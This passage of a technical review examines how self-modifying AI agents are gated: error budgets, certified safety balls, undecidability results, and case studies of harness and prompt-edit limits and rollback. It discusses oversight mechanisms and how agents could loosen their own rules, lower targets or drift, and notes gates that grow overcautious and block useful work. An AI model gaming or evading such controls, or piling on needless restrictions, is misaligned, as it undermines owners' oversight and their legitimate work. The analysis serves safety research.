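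One suggested schedule for dividing an error budget, $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, falls like $1/k^2$. Under this schedule, with the two bell curves above, the best possible gate would accept only about 0.6 safe candidates on average over the learner's whole life, even if every candidate were safe.

The result does not cover some schedules that shrink more slowly. Scrivens gives the example $\delta_n=1/(n\ln^2 n)$, starting from $n=2$. Its sum is finite, but raising each term to any power below 1 makes the sum infinite, so the bound no longer implies that improvement must end. For the bell curves, the best gate meets both demands with this schedule, or with $1/(n(\ln n)^q)$ for any $q>1$. These schedules work because they leave much more of the budget for later attempts. After a million attempts, about 3% of the total budget remains under $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, compared with one millionth under $1/[k(k+1)]$.

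Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for every such schedule. The expected number of acceptances, good and bad together, is at most $C\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total error budget and $C$ is now the largest value the ratio $\ell$ can take. If no result is more than $C$ times as likely from the actual candidate as from a worthless one, a test that passes worthless candidates with probability $\alpha_k$ passes the actual one with probability at most $C\alpha_k$. Summing this bound over all attempts gives $C\delta$.

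This result depends on having one finite $C$ for every attempt. Scores that follow a bell curve have no such limit, because a high enough score can favour the safe candidate by any factor, which is why the slow schedules work for them. There is a limit when each attempt consists of a fixed number of win-or-loss comparisons. With ten comparisons, a worthless candidate wins all ten with a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. Under the schedule $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, the seventh attempt's share of the risk is 0.00089, so from then on even a perfect record fails an exact test.

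With 512 comparisons, $C$ is $2^{512}$, and Wu and colleagues point out that this makes the bound useless for predicting when acceptances will stop. They also stress that a gate can control its lifetime risk without giving each attempt a share of a finite sum. For example, under the rule that allows every test the full 5% until the first failure, a learner could continue forever if all its candidates passed.

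### What a fixed risk buys

Most owners care about a finite number of attempts. For the bell curves, the best gate accepts every candidate whose score is above some threshold. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Delta$ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations, this gate accepts safe candidates with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+\Delta)$. The function flattens as $\delta$ grows, so dividing the total risk $B$ equally among $N$ attempts gives the most acceptances:

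$$U=N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac BN\right)+\Delta\right).$$

With $B=1$, $\Delta=1$ and 1,000 attempts, each attempt may pass an unsafe candidate with probability 0.001, which puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. The threshold is then 2.09 standard deviations above the average safe score, so 1.83% of safe candidates pass and the gate accepts about 18. With a million attempts, the threshold rises to 4.75 and the gate accepts only about 87, which is fewer than five times as many acceptances from a thousand times as many attempts.

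A total risk of 1 is also very generous, since it allows one harmful acceptance on average if every candidate is unsafe. With $B=0.05$, the numbers fall to about 2 in 1,000 attempts and 8 in a million.

Scrivens contrasts the 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a gate that relies on proof, but gets the larger figure simply by assuming that such a gate passes half of all safe candidates. The 87 also depends heavily on $\Delta$. The table uses the same formula with $B=1$ and all candidates safe.

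| Distance between the curves, $\Delta$ | Accepted in 1,000 attempts | Accepted in 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 18 | 87 |
| 3 | 464 | about 40,000 |
| 5 | 972 | about 597,000 |

Scrivens reports distances of 0.059 to 0.091 for three simulated or physical control systems, which would make the gate barely better than accepting candidates at random. But at a distance of 5, the ordinary gate beats the proof-based one. The important question is therefore whether $\Delta$ is fixed.

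### Paying for better evidence

A gate can often increase $\Delta$ by testing more. If the overlap comes from random measurement error, averaging 25 independent measurements divides the spread by five, so a $\Delta$ of 1 becomes 5. Collecting more evidence in this way changes the trade-off curve. Scrivens argues that an adaptive gate can't escape the conflict because adapting only moves it to a different point on the same curve, but that is true only while the evidence stays the same. The theorem's extension to changing distributions also requires a fixed limit on how well the evidence can ever separate the two groups.

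The extra testing can require relatively few checks. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) considers a checker that has at least a two-thirds chance of judging any given candidate correctly. The majority verdict of $N$ independent checks is then wrong with probability at most $e^{-N/18}$. With 249 checks, this probability is below one in a million, so the error probabilities over a million attempts would sum to less than 1, and the gate would still accept almost every safe candidate.

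The same holds for the test of gains described earlier. Under the schedule $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, about 9,900 cases would be enough to give a ten-point gain a 90% chance of passing at the millionth attempt, compared with 2,364 at the first.

But repetition removes only random error. If a checker usually approves a certain kind of harmful change, running it 249 times makes the wrong verdict more certain. Querying the same language model repeatedly may also produce the same mistake each time, which breaks the assumption of independence. And if a candidate behaves well on every available test but badly a month later, repeating those tests won't distinguish it from a safe one. In that case, more data can't remove the overlap between the two distributions.

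Ten-point gains can't continue for a million attempts, because a scale from 0 to 1 has room for only ten of them. An endless series of improvements must therefore include smaller and smaller gains, which take more testing to confirm.

### Accepting only changes inside a ball

The way out that Scrivens proposes is to accept only changes that provably stay within a safe distance of a certified version. Suppose version $\theta_0$ has a safety margin $m$, meaning that some measured quantity could worsen by $m$ before it reached the unsafe level. Suppose also that moving the weights by one unit can change that quantity by at most $L$, a number called a Lipschitz constant. The gate accepts a candidate $\theta$ only if

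$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|<r,\qquad r=\frac mL.$$

Within that distance the quantity changes by less than $Lr=m$, so every version inside the ball is safe. For example, if a robot stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle, and each unit of change moves its path by at most 5 centimetres, the gate can accept any change smaller than 2 units. The check requires one distance calculation and no new tests. The guarantee covers only the situations for which someone established $m$ and $L$.

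The ball test is a yes-or-no rule, and the inequality above covers every such rule whose evidence overlaps for safe and unsafe versions. The inequality doesn't limit the ball test only because the ball contains no unsafe versions, so there is no overlap inside it. A classifier that used distance from $\theta_0$ as its evidence could draw the same line. The advantage comes from knowing valid values of $m$ and $L$, which someone has to establish first, though Scrivens presents it as a difference between verifying changes and classifying them.

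In a small demonstration with a 240-parameter controller, all 200 versions sampled inside the ball were safe, but the ball's radius was only 0.0208. The largest test used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and allowed changes only to a low-rank adapter with 147,456 numbers. It measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 16.3, and a version counted as unsafe if its perplexity reached twice that. The test therefore measured whether the model still worked as a language model and did not check for harmful answers.

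All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it. Scrivens says that the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes. This is 50 of the 142 safe samples, so the figure depends on how many samples came from inside and outside the ball. Finding no unsafe changes in 50 samples is also compatible with an unsafe rate of almost 6% inside the ball.

The guarantee for GPT-2 depends on $L$, which Scrivens estimated rather than derived for this test. Probing 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five for safety gave a value of 0.168. As with random tests of a "safety basin", those probes could easily miss a harmful direction. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by 0.168 would give a radius of about 97, but the experiment used 2.53, which was half the length of the adapter's weight vector and as far as the probes had reached.

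Formulas that don't rely on probing give much smaller balls. For GPT-2, the calculated radius was about 0.00018 per layer, enough for 3.5 training steps. For a model shaped like Qwen-7B, with about seven billion weights, the radius was enough for 2.3 steps. Even these radii may be too large, because they fit a formula that omits a factor in the derivation for how much later layers can enlarge a change. Scrivens describes the guarantee as unconditional only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters.

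The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The basic inequality is standard, as Scrivens acknowledges, and anyone can check the figures of 18 and 87 with a table of the normal distribution. The claim that no bound can have a larger exponent is less convincing, because the supporting example uses normal distributions, for which a larger $\alpha$ gives a larger exponent. Much of the experimental support is in a companion paper, also by Scrivens.

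### How far can the learner travel?

Inside one ball of radius $r$, the gate can accept infinitely many changes at bounded risk, but the learner never gets further than $r$ from where it started. The ball is a write budget measured from that starting point. If the best version of the learner lies outside the ball, the learner will never reach it.

To go further, the owner has to move the centre. Suppose the learner has moved a distance $x$ from $\theta_0$. Without new measurements, all she knows is that the margin is still at least $m-Lx$, which allows a new ball of radius

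$$\frac{m-Lx}{L}=r-x.$$

That ball lies inside the old one, so moving the centre does not extend the certified region until someone certifies the new version. If every new centre has the full margin and the same $L$, then $k$ certified balls let the learner move up to $kr$ from its starting point. If the changes that improve performance also bring the learner closer to the unsafe level, each ball will be smaller than the last, and the total distance the learner can move may be limited.

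Scrivens assumes that establishing safety directly requires exhaustive simulation or formal proof. If the ball around each certified centre covers 3.5 training steps, the 30 steps used to fine-tune GPT-2 would need nine certified centres, and a run of 10,000 steps would need almost 2,900. If the certificates come from tests instead of proofs, each could be wrong, so the owner needs an error budget for them. The conflict between admitting improvements forever and keeping risk bounded then returns, but it involves fewer decisions because one certificate can cover many small changes.

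### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Even unlimited test data wouldn't let a gate recognise every improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, no gate can always finish with a yes or no answer, accept every real improvement, and reject everything else.

The proof scores a program 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on its own code. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than the incumbent. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about programs that refer to their own code, ensures that such a candidate exists.

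The problem remains if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, because the program that generates the list can include a candidate of this kind. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help either. If a random gate always finished and was wrong at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad candidate harder to construct, but one still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human.

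The result rules out a perfect gate, but not one that accepts improvements forever. A gate can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything, or avoid missing any improvement by accepting everything. A gate that demands a proof, like the one in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, can also avoid every false acceptance while still passing many useful changes. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, but it may accept infinitely many others if the score can keep rising.

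Limits on time and on the number of proposals restore both guarantees. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within $T$ steps, and the gate considers at most $B$ proposals, each of which must appear within a fixed time. The gate can then run every proposal for $T$ steps and return one that beats the incumbent, if any does. The trick from the proof no longer works, because a candidate that runs the whole gate takes longer than $T$ steps and scores 0.

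These guarantees apply only to the time-limited score, and the true score can fall while that one rises. Moser and colleagues give an example with 20 tasks. The first version of the learner solves all 20 correctly but too slowly, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes the learner fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, the timed score has risen to 10 and the true score has fallen from 20 to 10. A gate that measured the timed score perfectly would accept every update. They recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

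### What a good first step guarantees

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study learners that keep their language model fixed and rewrite the harness around it, meaning the prompts, code, tools and control loops. Their gate compares what a candidate gains on tasks that the incumbent fails with what it might lose on the rest. If $G$ is the candidate's gain on failed tasks, counted as a share of all tasks, $Z$ is the incumbent's failure rate and $D$ is the average size of the change on the other tasks, the overall gain is at least

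$$G-(1-Z)D.$$

For example, if the incumbent fails 40% of tasks, a candidate with $G=0.10$ and $D=0.05$ improves the average score by at least 0.07. The gate also subtracts allowances for measurement error. (This rule is also called "Two-Gate", but it has no capacity cap and is different from Wang and colleagues' rule.)

When the error budget covers the whole run, the guaranteed gains add up. A minimum gain per change limits how many changes the gate can accept, as it does under Wang and colleagues' rule.

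The gate may stop sooner because it counts the whole permitted change on previously successful tasks as a loss. If it allows an average change of 0.05 and the learner now fails 10% of tasks, it can't approve anything once the average score reaches 0.955, even with perfect measurements. A second rule from Cai and colleagues measures the candidate's actual losses and can approve improvements beyond that ceiling. But no further gain can exceed the remaining gap to a perfect score, and they prove that in the worst case the number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to one over that gap. The number their own method needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

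An experiment on programming problems shows how much a cautious gate can miss. Three ways of generating changes produced 96 candidates each. In later tests, between 26% and 38.5% of each group appeared to meet the chosen target, but the gate, which had only 48 validation tasks in each setting, had accepted just two of the 288. Those percentages come from three runs per task and are very uncertain, and meeting the target didn't guarantee an overall gain. But further runs confirmed that one rejected candidate was at least 5.5 percentage points better overall on the later tasks. The gate had rejected it because the lower bound on its gain on failed tasks was 0.038, below the target of 0.05.

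Cai and colleagues also prove that a successful first update does not guarantee any later progress if updates may change the harness in any way. They construct two cases with four tasks. In both, the learner starts by solving one task, and the gate correctly accepts an update that lets the learner solve two. The model, the tests, the updated learner's behaviour and the next edit it proposes are the same in both cases. That edit solves a third task in one case, but in the other neither it nor any later edit changes anything.

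No measurement at the first step can distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in what the later edit does to the harness. The gate works correctly in both cases and can still reject harmful edits later. The result depends on the assumption that the same edit could have any effect in an untested harness. An owner might rule out the second case by restricting edits to parts with known effects, but Cai and colleagues leave open which restrictions would preserve the chance of further improvement.

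## How are these limits built into language-model agents?

Developers usually build these limits into the software around the language model. That software can cap the agent's edits, restrict which parts it may change, or test its changes before keeping them. The six designs below use different combinations of these measures, and most of the studies report better performance. But none compares the same agent with and without its limits, so the gains may have come from better proposals or extra computation.

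### What these agents change

Most self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026 rewrite their prompts, memories, skills or code and leave the underlying model's weights alone. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* that this is practical because text edits are easy to inspect and undo, and are possible even when a model's developer keeps the weights private. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, which describes an agent called SEA, adds that the size of a change is easier to measure when the base model is frozen and only a few settings around it can change.

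The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of coding agents that modify their own code. It scores each modified agent on benchmarks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine waits for a proof. Tayebati and colleagues point out that it doesn't require a new version to keep solving the problems that the old one solved. It also has no budget on total change from the original code, so accepted edits could eventually replace most of the program. The search runs offline, which makes this less risky than it would be in an agent already in use.

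### Capping how much an agent can add

Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, describe a system with an unusually explicit write budget. The system, Steward, uses nine language-model agents to trade US shares in a simulated brokerage account. At the end of each quarter, one of the nine, called the reflector, reads a graded record of past decisions. It may then propose up to three changes to the other agents' prompts, each of which adds a short instruction or withdraws an earlier one. A program checks the additions against fixed rules:

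- An instruction must have between 20 and 300 characters and come with a justification that cites a number from the record.
- It goes into a marked section of the prompt, so it can't alter anything a person wrote.
- It must not closely repeat an existing instruction or contain words such as "always", "never" or "override".
- Each agent keeps at most ten of these instructions, and an eleventh pushes out the oldest.
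- One cycle can change at most three agents.

Each cycle's edits go into a single commit in the version history, so an operator can undo a quarter's changes with one command.

Proposals can edit only six agents. The list of permitted names excludes the Risk Manager, which can reject trades, and the Position Reviewer, which decides when to sell. Proposals also cannot change the code that sizes orders and enforces loss limits.

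Together, these rules limit both how far the system can move from the anchor and how fast it can change. Six agents with ten instructions of 300 characters each can hold at most 18,000 characters of self-written text, however long the system runs. At three instructions a quarter, filling that space would take five years.

The budget covers only the prompts, however. Every evening, the system also writes grades, forecasts and comments into a shared memory, which the agent in charge of the portfolio reads the next morning. These entries don't count towards the cap, but Steward limits them by showing the agent only recent ones, such as the last seven evening outlooks.

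The program that approves instructions checks their form but doesn't test whether they improve anything. In the first cycle, the reflector proposed one instruction of 282 characters, and the program withheld it because it exceeded the limit of 200, which was raised to 300 by the next cycle. The instruction was meant to shrink purchases made despite a serious warning. Feng and colleagues later replayed recorded mornings with and without it. The system still proposed ten such purchases without the instruction, and adding it left eight of them within one percentage point of their original size. The limit blocked an ineffective instruction only by luck, since it would also have blocked an effective one of the same length.

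That cycle produced the only instruction the system has applied to itself. The 185-character instruction required the agent that reviews each day's trading to make an explicit recommendation about any stock it had repeatedly listed as a missed opportunity. The researchers replayed ten evenings when the instruction applied, twice each. The requested wording appeared in 5 of the 20 replays, and in none under the old prompt. But the agent mentioned no more of the repeated misses than before (25 of 64, against 26), because its input didn't include the count the instruction relied on. Feng and colleagues suggest making a replay test part of the gate, which would catch such problems before the commit.

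The trading results can't show whether the budget worked, because they end on 10 September 2026 and the system applied its first self-written instruction on 30 September. Over the 102 trading days measured, Steward gained 5.0%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.4%.

Another way to limit edits is to have the agent choose from a fixed list. In Ma and Wu (2026), *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, an agent manages the training of a simulated shirt-folding robot. It may pick at most two features from the list per training round, plus one while idle. Ordinary code then decides how far each feature moves the training settings and keeps them within set ranges. This limits both how fast the settings change and where they can end up.

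Before a run starts, a person fixes the goal, the computing budget, the evaluation set and the conditions for release. The software stores a hash of these choices, a short code computed from them, and checks before every stage that the choices still match it. The agent therefore can't reach its target by lowering it or switching to an easier test. But nothing tests whether a chosen feature helps before the feature takes effect.

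Ma and Wu also tested whether changes survived crashes, interrupting runs at 24 different points with ten random seeds, for a total of 240 crashes. Every run recovered the same final result, but 30 repeated a call to the planner, the component that proposes changes. The repeated calls were harmless because the planner was a fixed table of rules that always gave the same answer. A language model might give a different answer, so a gate with an error budget would have to count the repeat as another attempt.

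### Letting an agent tighten its own rules

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, limits the direction of a change instead of its size. Every action by an agent must pass through a control layer, which issues a single-use permit for each action it approves. The agent may propose changes to the layer's rules, such as a risk threshold or a list of blocked actions. A change that tightens the rules takes effect automatically if it passes a set of tests, but one that loosens them always needs a person's approval.

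A program compares the old and new rules to determine whether the change is stricter or looser, so the agent can't get a looser rule through by describing it as stricter. Each proposal must include a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the software closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong. In the one change that Soni demonstrates, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 after several near misses.

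This rule would catch the edit "send emails without asking first" from the earlier office assistant example, which passed both the write budget and the commit rule. The edit removes a restriction, so it would go to the owner. But the rule needs permissions in a form that a program can compare, such as a list of allowed actions. When permissions are written in ordinary sentences, it is often unclear whether a change makes them stricter or looser.

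The design also has no limit on how much the rules can be tightened. An unattended system can only become more cautious, so it may gradually block useful work until a person loosens the rules.

Soni checked all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the control layer and found none in which an action took effect without a permit. The same checker found the fault in each of three deliberately broken versions, which shows that it can detect failures. But the simplified model leaves out the learned component that scores risk. If that component rates a dangerous action as safe, the control layer will issue a valid permit for it.

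A later version lets the system improve its abilities as well as its rules. It accepts a change only if tests show a real gain in correct answers, and the agent can't edit the acceptance criteria. In one run, a small model raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70% by adopting a strategy it had proposed. The system rejected a change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests.

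### Testing a rule before keeping it

In Tayebati and colleagues' Self-Healing Harness, the agent proposes rules for itself and the surrounding software determines which ones persist. The software scores the agent's work after every turn and notifies the agent when progress stalls or scores fall. The agent can then write a rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action".

To test the rule, the software replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two in which parts of its work scored well. The rule must raise the relevant measure, scored from 0 to 1, by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session, and it must not lower any measure by 0.05 or more in any session. When replay isn't possible, the software monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes rarer. This fallback is weaker than a two-step commit because the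 new rule is already active during those sessions.

The researchers ran the harness with four models on four sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections, and in 211 of those the rule had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A gate that tested only the original failure would have kept all 211. This is good evidence that edits that fix one failure often need wider testing.

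Some of the 211 conflicts may be noise, though. The gate compares the replay with a score recorded earlier, and agents perform differently between runs. An unusually good score tends to drop on replay, even if the new rule does nothing. With four measures in each of five sessions, a harmless rule has twenty chances to fail. If each measure had an independent 3% chance of dropping far enough by luck, the gate would reject about 46% of harmless rules. The same effect can help a worthless rule pass, because a second attempt at a failed task often goes better anyway. Replaying each session both with and without the rule would remove this bias.

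There is also no cap on the number of rules, which may have hurt performance in one run. With GPT-5.6-Luna on app-based tasks, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. The harness's advantage over the unmodified agent fell from +0.017 to −0.016, even though every rule had passed individually. The rules may have conflicted with one another, or the added text may have distracted the model. A second check retests all the active rules together, but it covers only stored sessions and reacts only to drops of at least 0.05, so it couldn't detect such a small, widespread decline. A cap might have helped, but another model kept its advantage on the same tasks with 47 rules, so the right cap is unclear.

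SEA has a stricter gate for changes to its working routine, such as how long it may read code before it must start editing. The gate runs the old and new routines on the same tasks and draws on a fixed error budget, as in Wu and colleagues' rule. But it accepts a change even if its cautious estimate of the gain is below zero by up to a set tolerance, so small losses could add up.

The main experiment on SEA didn't use this gate, because it would have taken too long. SEA attempted 52 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With its additional tools, one strong base model solved 28 instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. One of the tools lets the model write tests from a bug report and check its repairs against them. The gains therefore come from better search for solutions and aren't evidence for or against the gate. Each result is from a single run.

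A simpler gate in SEA shows the value of measurement. Many of the model's proposed edits didn't match the current code. The gate tested an obvious fix, stripping out stray formatting marks, on 34 failed edits and rejected it because it repaired none of them. Most of the edits had failed because they targeted code that was no longer there.

### Watching for drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure how far a model moves from its starting point over repeated rounds of improvement. Their model, Qwen3-8B, revised its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the system compared the current answer with the first one:

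$$\text{drift}=0.38\,d_{\text{meaning}}+0.12\,d_{\text{words}}+0.21\,d_{\text{format}}+0.29\,d_{\text{distribution}}.$$

The first three terms measure changes in the answer's meaning, vocabulary and layout, and the last measures change across a series of recent answers. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgements of drift on a small set of trial tasks. Revision stops if the total exceeds 0.44, an answer breaks all its constraints, the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or quality has barely changed for three cycles. No check confirms each revision, so these conditions act as an emergency stop rather than a commit rule.

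Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. All 170 constraint violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 were fabrications.

The index compares each answer with the first one, which gives the system a fixed reference point, but changes in answers are a poor guide to changes in goals. Correcting a completely wrong answer counts as drift, while changing one digit in the result of a long calculation barely affects the index. The "improved model" in each cycle is the same model with a new prompt for the same task, so the experiment doesn't show whether small changes build up as an agent moves from one task to another.

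The reported figures are also inconsistent. Sahoo and colleagues say in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did. They also count 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for every task, although the stopping rules should have ended most tasks earlier. They say that a system without these safeguards would probably drift more, but they didn't run one.

### Did the limits produce the gains?

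The table shows what each study compared. Antahkarana is the name of Soni's system, and GuardrailLoop is Ma and Wu's.

| System | What it limits | What confirms a change | Comparison in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | Number, length and place of prompt edits | A program that checks form only | Prompts with and without a new instruction |
| Self-Healing Harness | Damage to tested cases, but not the number of rules | Replay of up to five sessions, or a three-session trial | Rules and gate together against neither |
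| Antahkarana | Direction of rule changes | Tests if stricter, a person if looser | No run without the gate |
| GuardrailLoop | Choice of features, range of settings, computing time | No test of individual features | With and without new features, all limits on |
| SEA | Total risk of a false commit | A statistical test on paired runs | With and without extra tools, gate off |
| SAHOO | Distance from the first answer | Nothing for each revision, only stopping rules | No run without monitoring |

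GuardrailLoop reports the clearest difference between two versions of an agent. All 50 runs reached their target when the agent could add features between training rounds, and none did when it couldn't. The successful runs needed an average of 103 simulated GPU-hours, while the others used up their budget of 160. But the limits were on in every run, so the experiment measures the benefit of self-modification, not the limits. Ma and Wu also calibrated the simulator so that the agent could reach the target using the permitted features. They present the result as a check that the mechanism works.

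The Self-Healing Harness was tested on real models, but the comparison changes several things at once. Only the agent with the harness receives notices about its mistakes, writes rules and has a gate. Its average score was higher in all sixteen comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two, with gains of 0.022 and 0.032. With the harness, running the models cost 1.72 times as much, and the work took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

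One part of the experiment suggests that the gate wasn't necessary for the gains. On a set of ten command-line tasks, replay was impossible and the weaker trial rejected no rules, yet agents with the harness still scored higher on average with all four models. Ten tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with the notices and rules producing most of the gains.

Feng and colleagues did test some of Steward's trading limits by removing them. In a simulation covering 2015 to 2026, they ran 50 random ways of picking shares with and without the system's stops, caps and other trading rules. The median worst fall from a peak was 28% with the rules and 37% without. This supports keeping the trading rules out of the agents' reach, but it doesn't show that the agents would have weakened them.

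A change can also look successful because of how the study measures success. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) let six AI evaluators make one approved change to the rule for combining their votes. The evaluators then accepted three of six technical proposals instead of two, and all the fixed requirements still held. But the study measured success only by the number of proposals accepted, which a more lenient rule would raise even if the decisions were no better.

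ZayxShawn's comparison of a strict and a lenient gate, described earlier, comes closer to isolating the effect of a limit, but it didn't involve an agent working over a long period.

Tayebati and colleagues describe a comparison that their study lacks. One agent would test each rule before keeping it, and an otherwise identical agent would keep every rule immediately. Both agents would later run the same check on the full set. The researchers expect the second agent to collect rules faster and to damage more of its earlier abilities. They also recognise that the rules the first agent rejects might be harmless, or that the later check might catch the damage anyway. A similar experiment on write budgets would keep the test for new rules the same and vary the maximum number of rules.

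## When can a committed change not be undone?

A learner's owner can fully undo a committed change only if she has a complete copy of the earlier state and the change has had no effects beyond what that copy can restore. Restoring an old instruction file doesn't recall emails that the learner sent under the new one, and it may leave behind notes and skills that the learner wrote in the meantime. This is a reason to test permanent changes before committing them, as long as the test is informative and the delay doesn't do too much harm.

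### What a backup leaves out

Suppose the gate accepts a new instruction on Monday telling the office assistant to answer customers' questions about prices directly. On Friday, the owner discovers that the assistant has been quoting from an old price list. She can restore the earlier file in a minute, but some customers have already placed orders at the old prices. The assistant has also saved notes on those conversations and added a second instruction that builds on the first. The week's work and the money spent running the model are lost too.

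In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish an agent's context, the information and reasoning it has accumulated during a task, from the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but actions can't always be reversed, and they fall into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating a file has an exact inverse. Sending an email has no inverse, but a correction may be good enough. A settled payment, or the deletion of the only copy of some data, has no practical remedy. Using a more capable model doesn't change an action's class, so Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the tools, for example to postpone irreversible steps.

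*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside the system may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The price emails fail the third condition, however good the backup is.

A rollback can also cause new harm. If an assistant pays an invoice on Tuesday and its owner restores Monday's memory on Wednesday, the assistant has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists such repeated actions among the dangers of restarting an agent. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any rollback mechanism. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, can roll back local changes, but it delays, audits or compensates for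 messages and other external effects.

### Losing the work that came afterwards

Restoring a complete backup also removes any good changes made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files that an agent had edited and another writer had then changed. Restoring the agent's starting copy erased the other writer's work in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the two changes were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both changes were to the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

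In one database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect rollback.

A write can also destroy the version the owner would want to restore. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a skill store with a size limit, in which new skills replace the least used ones. Deleting a new skill later doesn't bring back the one it replaced. A size limit can therefore make rollback harder, unless the owner archives whatever the learner discards.

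### When a bad skill has descendants

Removing only the bad change keeps the later work, but some of that work may have inherited the fault. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied this in an agent that solves tasks by typing computer commands. After each of five rounds on the same 50 tasks, the agent wrote short skills based on its experience, and all of them went into its context for the next round. The model's weights never changed.

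| Stage | Skills in the pool | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 35 | 48% |
| Round 2 | 68 | 60% |
| Round 3 | 105 | 62% |
| Round 4 | 141 | 52% |
| Round 5 | 179 | 50% |
| Round 5 after deleting eight harmful skills | 171 | 52% |

Shang and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to inherited flaws. The agent can see its old skills when it writes new ones, so a flaw can pass into skills that never mention its source. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version-control program, led to two more skills in the next round. After the researchers deleted the first skill, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

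Performance fell by 12.3 percentage points from its peak, and deleting the eight skills recovered 1.7 of them, or 14%. (The paper's figure of 17% comes from rounded scores, 2 points out of 12.) Deleting their descendants as well recovered 6.7 points, but this used information about each skill's origins that ordinary skill libraries don't record.

These numbers are very uncertain. The agent tried each task three times, so 1.7 points is two or three attempts out of 150, and the 95% confidence intervals around the scores are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues rely on the rise and fall of the whole curve instead of the difference between any two rounds. But a pool of 171 skills may also be too long or contradictory for the model to use well, wherever the skills came from. Deleting the same number of skills at random would help separate these explanations.

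The paper calls the damage "structurally irreversible", which is too strong. The skills were text and the weights were fixed, so loading the 105 skills from round 3 would have restored the agent that solved 62% of the tasks, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment shows that a pool is hard to repair by deleting selected skills, which is a good reason to save the whole pool after every round.

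It also gives some support for checking skills before they take effect. With a gate that tested new skills individually and then together, the agent reached 72% in round 5 with only 37 skills. But the agent was tested on the same 50 tasks it learned from, so the score probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. However, on 200 shorter tasks from another benchmark, the agent did better with all 179 skills from the ungated pool (65.5% solved) than with three handwritten ones (57.5%).

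Selective deletion can work if it removes every copy of the knowledge. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents learned to build towers in a world with a limited supply of blocks. Researchers erased every mention of one technique, breaking a rock to make more blocks, from one agent's memory files. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. Removing a source skill, by contrast, leaves the skills derived from it in place.

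Showing that a repair has worked is harder than showing that a fault exists, because one failure proves the fault, but a repair has to hold wherever the old influence might reappear. Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 683 papers for *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) and found little evidence about repairing descendants or about what happens when a repaired agent starts learning again.

### Reverting one layer

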